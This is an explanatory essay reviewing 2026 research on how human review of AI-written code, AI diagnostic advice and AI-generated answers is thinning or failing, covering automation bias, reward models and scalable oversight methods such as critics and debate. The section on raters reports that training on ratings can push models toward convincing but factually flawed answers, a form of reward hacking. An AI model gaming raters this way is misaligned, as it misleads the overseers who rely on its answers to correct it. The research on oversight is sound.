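Programmers once held formal inspections, in which a group with assigned roles met to go through a program. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the lighter process that replaced these meetings. A programmer submits a pull request, and one or more colleagues read the changed lines and comment on them. The programmer revises the change until a reviewer accepts or rejects it. Reviewers look for defects and possible improvements. They also learn how the program works by reading each other's code, so that several people can maintain it.

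Software projects usually run automated tests as well, which give the code a known input and compare the result with the expected one. Suppose an online shop wants to take 10 per cent off orders above £100, and a test confirms that a £200 order costs £180. The test covers only a case that somebody thought of. A reviewer who knows the shop can also ask whether the code does what the shop needs, for example whether the discount should apply to gift vouchers.

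Even before AI, code reviews typically involved few people, short discussions and rapid approval, according to earlier research cited in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). A competent reviewer may read ten lines closely and approve them without comment, but the record would look the same if the reviewer had never opened the file.

### A company that doubled its output

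He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools. The researchers' data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

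The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

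The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

The share of pull requests that people commented on also fell, from about 39 per cent at first to about 21 per cent at the end, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, these percentages understate how much the work changed. The table gives a rough calculation for every 100 pull requests at the start, assuming that the shares and the volumes cover the same dates.

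| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

On these figures, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

Reviewers seemed to scrutinise AI-written changes at least as closely as other changes. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written ones drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge. They were no less likely to receive a human review and went through no more rounds of revision. The researchers think reviewers engaged more with this code, though it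 may also have been more complex in ways that line counts do not measure. But human review became rarer across the company, where about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-written by the end.

The company's delays also looked less serious than they were. Among merged pull requests that received human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the increase. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Among all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours, then fell because more changes bypassed a full human review, and late in the period the company began approving some automatically. A manager who saw only the overall figure could have thought the reviewers had caught up.

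### What a flat revert rate can show

If reviewers let many more faults through, developers might have to make more *reverts*, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes. At the company, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues also call the merge rate essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent.

Developers who submitted AI-written changes were more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository (where a project's code is kept) within a week, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by nearly the same margin. This suggests that they were busier in general and not spending an unusual amount of time on repairs.

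These results are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because somebody would have had to remove the new code if much of it had been unusable. They are much weaker evidence that the share of faulty changes stayed the same. A change is reverted only after someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Someone with twice as much code to watch may do each of these less often.

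An invented example shows how a flat rate could hide a rise in faults.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Faulty changes | 50 (5%) | 300 (10%) |
| Faults that people notice | 20 (40%) | 60 (20%) |
| Changes reverted | 10 | 30 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |

The share of changes that are faulty doubles and the share of those faults that people notice halves, so the revert rate stays at 1 per cent. The number of unnoticed faults rises from 30 to 240.

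Some faults take months to appear, and the study ended in April 2026, just as output peaked. Code can also work but be so hard to understand that the next change takes much longer, and counting reverts would not detect this. The researchers also estimate that bug fixes by the company's developers grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all their pull requests. They did not have the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones.

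The merge rate is even less informative, because it will be high if reviewers approve nearly everything, and they had begun to check less before approving.

### Open-source projects

Anyone can read the code in open-source projects, and usually the reviews too. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. All were in public projects with at least 100 stars, a measure of popularity. About 61 per cent had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed another 23 per cent, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16 per cent.

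These figures do not show that people neglect code because an AI wrote it. In the projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, a person visibly took part in the review of 30.1 per cent of the AI-written ones and 30.8 per cent of the human-written ones. The low overall figure comes largely from the other projects, where about 74 per cent of the AI-written pull requests had no recorded review, so review may depend more on how a project works than on who wrote the code.

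However, about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 per cent on human-written changes. Someone giving an instruction may have read the change carefully, or may just be passing an error message back to the agent. Duma and colleagues also had to count a silent approval as no review, so the true number of reviews is higher than they report, but they counted a brief "looks good to me" as human review.

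In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared newcomers to a project with contributors who had already written code in it. Of the 13,618 merged pull requests that newcomers had produced with AI, 11,817 (about 87 per cent) had no comment or review from another person. For newcomers who had worked without AI, the share was 23 per cent. (The paper's summary gives approximately 80 per cent for newcomers who used AI, which matches the figure for all contributors who used it.) Newcomers' changes received more reviews on average than those of established contributors when written without AI, but fewer when written with it.

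Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may be using AI for small, easy tasks. The newcomers' AI-assisted changes also merged after about four hours on average, which is very fast for work by strangers. Some of these newcomers may have been established members using a second account, since the researchers did not link accounts belonging to the same person. The contrast is still large, and it matters because newcomers are the contributors most likely to misunderstand how a project works.

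Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 repositories from projects that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before programming agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a pull request as AI-written if an AI tool had left a trace in its records. By the end, 17 per cent of pull requests had such a trace, but many tools leave none, so the rest must include some AI-written work too.

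Whether reviewers neglected the AI-written changes depends on the counting method. The table shows the share of merged pull requests with a human review in June 2026.

| | Counting every pull request equally | Weighting projects by their contributors |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 79% | 78% |
| Detected AI use | 71% | 78% |
| Accounts with very high output | 20% | 44% |

The gap between the first two rows disappears in the second column. Suppose one project has ten contributors, and people review 80 of its 100 AI-written changes. Another has one contributor, and people review 20 of 100. Counting every change equally gives a review rate of 50 per cent, but weighting the projects by contributors gives about 75. Counting changes equally is better for estimating how much AI-written code goes into use without human review. Weighting by contributors is better for finding out whether a typical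 contributor works in a project that treats AI code differently, and here it shows no consistent difference.

The last row covers 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call these "fleet" accounts and describe them as using automation, but selected them by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote the code. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20 per cent by June 2026. In projects that were active throughout the study, the June 2026 figure was 44 per cent. Over the same period, the 42 accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5 to 15 per cent.

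Comments per thousand lines also fell by more than half, even on changes with no detected AI use. Most of that drop came from pull requests becoming much longer. Dividing the study's comments by the number of reviewed pull requests gives about 1.45 comments each in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a fall of roughly a quarter. Some of the extra lines may have been in files that nobody needs to read closely, since the count included automatically generated ones.

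### What reviewers say about the work

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026, because records cannot show why a reviewer approved something. In the survey, 47 per cent said they now failed more often to review as thoroughly as they wanted, while 19 per cent said this happened less often. One interviewee said that colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review", and another said that many people "just rubber stamp" pull requests.

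Authors often cannot help with the review. Almost half of those surveyed said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26 per cent said this happened less often. One interviewee recalled asking an author why the code did something and being told that the AI had written it that way. Another had tried to coach an author's AI through the corrections, without success. Reviewers used to look less closely at work from colleagues with good records, but one said he now had to treat every change as if an intern had written it.

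But the same survey found that pull requests lacked necessary context less often than before, probably because AI is good at writing descriptions. Developers did not report a significant rise in code that broke their team's conventions. About 71 per cent said their reviews had moved towards larger questions, such as the design and purpose of a change. This could be an improvement if AI reliably finds the small errors, but some interviewees had made the change because they had no time for the details.

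AI reviewers had not solved the problem of volume. Most developers who used them thought reviews became better and faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who did not, perhaps because those with the most work were the most willing to try it. Only about 9 per cent of the people invited gave usable answers, and people with complaints may have been more willing to respond.

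Reviewers elsewhere say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61 per cent said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If they still had doubts, 19 per cent said they would block a human-written change, compared with 44 per cent for an AI-written one. With AI-written code, they were also more likely to want to reason through the critical cases themselves instead of relying on test coverage.

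Reviewers may not act on such intentions when the code is difficult. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. Telling them that an AI had written the revision made no clear difference, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This finding is more relevant here than any count of approvals, because it links complexity to the approval of incorrect work.

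A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a correct change from a reviewable one. Code may be correct but come with no explanation of its purpose, no evidence of testing and nobody to maintain it. The reviewer then has to supply what the author left out. Some projects try to prevent this with rules. The paper cites Hora and Robbes's survey of 1,000 popular repositories, which found that 118 had a policy on AI. Most of those policies allowed AI-assisted contributions, and about three-quarters required human involvement.

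### Working code that people reject

In 2026 one engineer supervised the conversion of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the work took 11 days. The engineer could not have reviewed the code line by line, because reading that much code in 11 days would mean reading about 34 lines a minute, day and night.

When AI converts an existing program, the new code is easier to test than most because the old program supplies the expected answers. Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and look for differences without understanding every line. But the comparison covers only the inputs they try. It also doesn't show whether the new code will be easy to change, or whether it contains a fault copied from the old program.

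New features have no older version to compare with, so more depends on the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied AI-written code that passes its tests but that project maintainers would not merge. Both the test result and the maintainers' decision can be correct. For example, a change might fix the reported bug by adding a second copy of a function the program already has. Every test passes, but a programmer who later corrects one copy may not know about the other.

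Tests also sometimes miss a plain error. An interviewee told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change to an email program that fixed the intended problem but would have broken the way people almost always view their mail. The team realised this only after merging the change. Finding such a fault takes knowledge of how people use the program, and a reviewer who checks only whether the reported problem is gone may approve the change.

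The same difficulty arises when AI carries out research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering. The original authors, who knew the research questions well, rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that agents can do all the engineering and still produce research that experts reject.

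An experiment can run without errors and still fail to answer the question it was designed for. Suppose an agent compares two ways of training a model and reports that the new one is 5 per cent better, but it gave the new method twice as much training time. The code has no bugs, the figures are accurate, and repeating the experiment would give the same result. A reviewer has to check whether the comparison was fair, which requires understanding the research as well as the program.

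### Inside the AI laboratories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Google says its engineers approve the AI-generated code. The laboratories use much of their software to build their next models. A fault in the training code can affect the finished model and may go unnoticed. If someone does find it, the company may have to train the model again to remove it, which may be expensive.

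Some staff say they no longer read much of the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that human researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work driven by models, and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. He wrote that they now had no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first had produced. In a report by Anthropic, an employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

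Bodkin and colleagues quote these remarks in a paper that argues for more human oversight, and three people cannot represent thousands of employees. But the three are describing their own work, and they have no obvious incentive to admit publicly that they do not understand it. Their remarks also fit Anthropic's own forecast that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude, the company's AI model, produces it.

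The laboratories do not claim that someone reads every line of code, but they describe other safeguards. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption and placed the company at step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 3, other programs review the code automatically, the company controls what information goes into its agents, and people intervene only when something looks wrong. At step 4, AI starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands may run at once.

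Automatic review can catch many errors faster than a person could, though an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Automatic review also depends on the system identifying which cases a person needs to see. The engineers who checked the Sleipner platform by hand had a similar problem, because they used the software's output to decide where to look.

Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude "leads", and put the figure at 26 per cent in August 2026. It defines leading as completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects Claude's course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand what they approve. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how often people intervene in agents' work, but a fall in these figures would be as hard to interpret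 as a fall in the override rate.

Both companies have had outside auditors certify how they manage AI under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The certificates cover model development, but certification checks whether management processes exist and does not test what the staff understand. Haddon-Cave criticised auditors of military safety cases for a similar emphasis on process.

The two companies have also promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Those evaluators could examine far more than an outside auditor who reads a company's documents. The commitments do not include testing whether staff understand the code they approve, so Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which the people responsible for a piece of work would have to explain it without AI help.

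Some software companies have gone further and deliberately removed human reviewers. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Debian, a long-established open-source project, instead requires human review of every pull request. StrongDM's rule is at least less misleading than having an engineer approve a pull request without reading it, because the rule makes it clear that no person has checked the code.

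## Doctors and other professionals reviewing AI advice

Unlike records of code review, experiments can show how many errors reviewers miss, because the experimenter picks cases with known answers and decides when the AI will be wrong. Many of these experiments have tested doctors, who increasingly have to supervise AI systems that read scans and recordings.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to each classify 40 digital heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told the physicians that the system was 96 per cent accurate, but had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell over four stages of ten recordings each, from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and then 0 per cent. In the last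 stage, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent in the first stage to 58 per cent in the last. At first they did worse than the AI they were supervising. From the second stage on they did better than the AI but worse than physicians working alone, as measured by the answers that half of the participants gave before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of those initial answers did not change significantly, so harder recordings or tiredness probably did not cause the fall.

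Afterwards, only six of the physicians (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5 per cent said they had noticed. The physicians had listened to every recording, so their review was not just a formality.

To estimate what they could have noticed, suppose a doctor working alone is right about 80 per cent of the recordings and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The last column gives the number of disagreements to expect in each stage.

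| Stage | AI answers right, out of 10 | Normal hearts called abnormal | Abnormal hearts called normal | Expected disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

In the third stage, the AI gave the answer "abnormal" for three of the five normal hearts and three of the five abnormal ones, so its advice was no more accurate than a coin toss. The procedure did not include telling participants the right answers, and a doctor who disagrees with the AI can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them is wrong. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell even though those answers were as accurate as before, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants may have blamed their own hearing because they had been told the system was 96 per cent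 accurate.

The trial tested only one skill, and a doctor in a clinic would also have the patient and other measurements. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians, although experience made no difference to the results. The failure was unusually abrupt, and a slow or intermittent fault might be even harder to notice. Because the last stage combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, the trial can't show which did more harm.

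### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One proposed safeguard is to make reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. They then have to examine the evidence themselves, and the AI's answer should only refine their opinion. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help, but in the last stage the physicians who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

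That gap is little more than one recording in ten, and each group had only 24 people, whose scores varied widely. The result is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that it was not the safeguard the researchers had hoped for. In the last stage, the AI contradicted every correct first answer. If 80 per cent of the first answers were correct, and physicians never changed an answer that the AI agreed with, a final score of 52 per cent means they gave up about a third of their correct answers.

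The answers doctors give before seeing the AI's may be more useful to a hospital than to the doctors themselves. A hospital that stored them could compare them with the AI's answers over hundreds of cases, and would see disagreements rising even if no individual doctor did. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect a malfunction than physicians treating patients under time pressure. Judging first may also help doctors keep their skills, though it takes some time.

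### Wrong suggestions on scans

An earlier experiment found a larger effect among specialists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign breast X-rays to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The group sizes in the table come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

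| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions nearly halved the accuracy of even the very experienced readers. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, and it was wrong far more often than a hospital would probably accept.

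A later study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. It compared their readings using a commercial AI product with their own earlier, unaided readings. According to AuntMinnie's July 2026 trade-press report, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader found 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI missed when working without AI, and 39 per cent when working with it.

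False alarms had no such effect. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21 per cent without it. In one healthy case, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so with the AI, although it had put three marks on the images. Readers can inspect a mark and reject it, but nothing prompts them to look again at a cancer the AI has left unmarked. Eye tracking showed that readers looked only slightly less often, and for slightly less time, at the images of cancers the AI had missed, so reduced attention may explain only part of the fall. The test was unlike ordinary screening because 40 of its 60 cases were cancers.

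Experience sometimes protects readers from being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers working without AI rated 63 per cent of brain scans unremarkable. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) on the same scans, they rated only 23 per cent unremarkable. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent unremarkable both times. The study had only nine readers, and these figures concern false alarms, which the British readers also resisted.

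Such experiments do not show that screening is worse with AI, because they include far more AI errors than a working programme would. An AI that directs attention to the right place helps the reader, as happened in an eye-tracking study reported in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a Swedish trial found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 5.1 without. A German study of more than 460,000 women found 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in detection. Even if the gain is repeated elsewhere, it would not show that readers catch the cancers the AI misses, since a programme can find more cancers overall while its readers overlook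 more of the ones the AI misses.

### Teachers correcting a mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that whether experts defer to an AI can depend on the kind of mistake it makes. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. A checklist showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. In one version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and 5 was too harsh. In the other one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and 5 was too generous. The teachers then gave their own mark.

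When the 5 was too harsh and was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points away from the fair one. Attributing it to an AI increased this error by 0.3 of a point, or 22 per cent. When the 5 was too generous, the average error was 1.9 points if it was attributed to a colleague and 1.8 if it was attributed to an AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The teachers therefore deferred more to the AI only when it was strict. They also left much of a colleague's mistake uncorrected, so most of the remaining error was unrelated to AI.

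The checklist revealed the answer, so the experiment tested whether teachers would overrule a mark, not whether they could find a hidden error. The researchers attribute much of the effect to how capable the teachers thought the AI was. That explanation is less well supported than the main result, because the teachers rated the AI's ability only after they had given their marks, and the paper reports that they rated it below a colleague's in both versions.

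### Call workers and a faulty risk score

Real decisions provide stronger evidence against simple deference. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 to help workers on its child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In the highest-risk cases, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A software fault gave some calls the wrong score, which the county discovered only later. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the workers had seen with those the system should have shown.

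When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, workers sent almost 60 per cent of calls for investigation, compared with about 30 per cent of other calls in that range. The investigations supported their judgement, because the agency offered services to more than half of the families it investigated in the first group and 15 per cent of those it investigated in the second. The workers also took some account of the tool. Among calls whose correct score was in the highest-risk category, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58 per cent before the tool arrived to 71 per cent afterwards.

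Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls that the system flagged for near-compulsory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear sign of correcting overestimates. The fault often changed a score only slightly, and the proper score was itself a prediction, so a worker who agreed with the proper score could still be wrong about the child. The workers seem to have compensated for individual wrong scores without discovering the fault that caused them. Many of the physicians likewise overrode some wrong answers without noticing that the AI was failing.

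### Why the call workers did better

The call workers had heard the call and could look up the county's records, where the entries that the software had misread were still correct. This gave them something close to an independent check, while the physicians had only the same recording that the AI had supposedly judged. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider the workers' access to other information a key reason for the result. They add that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and that people trained with it might do less well.

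Feedback on past decisions may also have helped. When a worker referred a call for investigation, a social worker visited the family and decided whether to open a case, so the county had some evidence of whether the investigation was needed. It had no such evidence for calls that workers turned away. The study did not test whether workers learned from the outcomes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also credit the workers' authority to disagree. But authority can't be enough, since the physicians and teachers could overrule the AI without asking a supervisor and often didn't. Information can't be enough either, because the teachers had a list of the correct answers. The call workers were also deciding about real children, while nothing in the experiments depended on the participants' answers. The studies differ in too many ways for anyone to say which of these factors mattered most.

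### Short answers and long calculations

In these tasks, the reviewer usually could not see the reasons for the result. The hotline tool gave a number, and the heart-sound system gave a single word. A reviewer who doesn't have time to follow a long calculation is in much the same position, even if the reasons are written out. Asking the AI to explain itself may not solve this. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

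The same review reports that people defer more to an AI's answer when the answer is harder to verify. If so, reviewers of a long proof or safety document may defer even more than the physicians did, although none of these experiments tested this.

Each answer here was short, which is the important difference from a complex engineering report. A doctor can replay a heart sound and form an opinion before seeing the AI's, but an engineer can't analyse a whole platform before opening the report, and could form an early opinion on only a few quantities, such as the force on one wall. A doctor who suspects an error also has only one answer to reconsider, whereas the reviewer of a long calculation may have to find one wrong step among thousands of correct ones.

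## Raters judging AI answers they cannot check

AI companies pay people to judge a model's answers, then use those judgements to train the model. An error that a rater misses can therefore affect the answers the model later gives to everyone, whereas a doctor who accepts a wrong reading from an AI makes a mistake about one patient. The raters are often contractors and may know little about the subject of the answers they judge.

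### How a rating changes a model

The usual method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps at OpenAI. A model writes several answers to the same question, and raters score or rank them. Engineers then train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' judgements. After that, the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them without a person having to read them, and the training software adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

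A common formula links the scores of two answers, a and b, to the chance P that a rater prefers the first:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b))

If raters prefer the first answer three times out of four, training moves the scores apart until the first answer's score, a, exceeds the second's, b, by about 1.1. The formula has no term for correctness, so the reward model can learn about it only from the raters' choices.

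Suppose raters compare right answers with wrong ones and find the error in 20 per cent of the pairs. In the other 80 per cent, they pick whichever answer looks better. If the right answer looks better in half of those pairs, raters prefer it in 60 per cent of all pairs (20 + 40), and the reward model learns to score right answers a little higher. If the right answer looks better in only a quarter of those pairs, raters prefer it in 40 per cent of all pairs (20 + 20), and the reward model learns to score wrong answers higher, even though the raters may be just as conscientious.

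Training an AI model on ratings can lead raters to accept wrong answers more often. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which such training encouraged convincing but factually flawed answers. Using an AI model as the rater is cheaper but doesn't remove the problem, which gets worse when the AI judge is weaker than the model it rates.

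### Scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* is researchers' term for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge unaided. Its focus has shifted slightly, from reviewers' limited time to their limited ability. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of training a system with limited human oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues used it for supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs.

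A remedy for the second shortage is hard to test because showing that it works requires knowing whether the answers are right. Bowman and colleagues used "sandwiching", a design Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants use the model without expert help, and the experts judge the results only at the end.

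### Working with an unreliable assistant

In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues used questions with known answers instead of experts. One set came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other was about short stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. The assistant was far weaker than current models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

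| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of participants with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, because the participants found ways to test its answers. They asked it for quotations and looked them up in the story. On the exam questions, they asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the answers were consistent. One participant asked for background facts before asking for help with the question, to avoid being drawn towards a false answer.

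The study was small, with five people for each task. The researchers excluded one person from each group for scoring too high alone (84 and 89 per cent). This kept the remaining participants less capable than the model but made it harder to see cases where the assistant failed to help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which of their methods worked, something raters in real training can rarely do.

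Confidence was a poor guide to the remaining errors. The four people answering exam questions reached the maximum combined confidence on 84 of the 100, and 81 per cent of those answers were right. About 16 of the group's 22 wrong answers were therefore given with maximum confidence. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to dispute it.

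### An AI that criticises code

OpenAI tried giving raters an AI critic called CriticGPT, a 2024 model of the GPT-4 family. It read a question and an answer containing program code, and commented on passages it considered wrong. To train and test it, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors recorded each bug and were asked to confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. A second test set contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a rater had already caught.

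Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who wrote them. They preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time for planted bugs and 63 per cent for natural ones. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They made fewer comments than the model, and some did not know the software libraries involved.

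Neither set shows how many natural bugs go unnoticed. The planted bugs were harder to find and more serious than the model's typical mistakes, and the natural ones had all been found by someone. McAleese and colleagues came closer to measuring missed errors by using ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a second rater read the answer with the critique. Second raters marked the answer down substantially in 24 per cent of these cases, compared with 6 per cent of "flawless" answers in a separate test without critiques. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24 per cent figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. A persuasive but mistaken critique could also have led a rater to mark down a good answer.

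CriticGPT reported bugs that did not exist, and it raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. All the code was short, and the researchers did not test bugs that are spread across many parts of a program.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics with newer models, using a weaker AI as the judge. The judge saw a complete programming or logic problem with a proposed solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. Some judges also read a critic's assessment, while others read only the solver's defence of its own work. In three of the five combinations of models, the critic raised the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, and in the other two it made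 no difference.

Where critics helped, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. For training, reducing wrong acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong solution rewards faulty reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

In the two unsuccessful combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors. Those judges also checked the solutions much less often once they had a critique to read, and they treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. But the drop in checking is a good reason to measure a reviewer's detection rate with and without a critic before relying on the critic.

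### Two AIs before a judge

A rater who reads a critique still has to decide whether it is fair. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker AI decides between them. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In the strict form of debate, the judge rules on only one small part of the dispute, and that ruling determines which AI wins.

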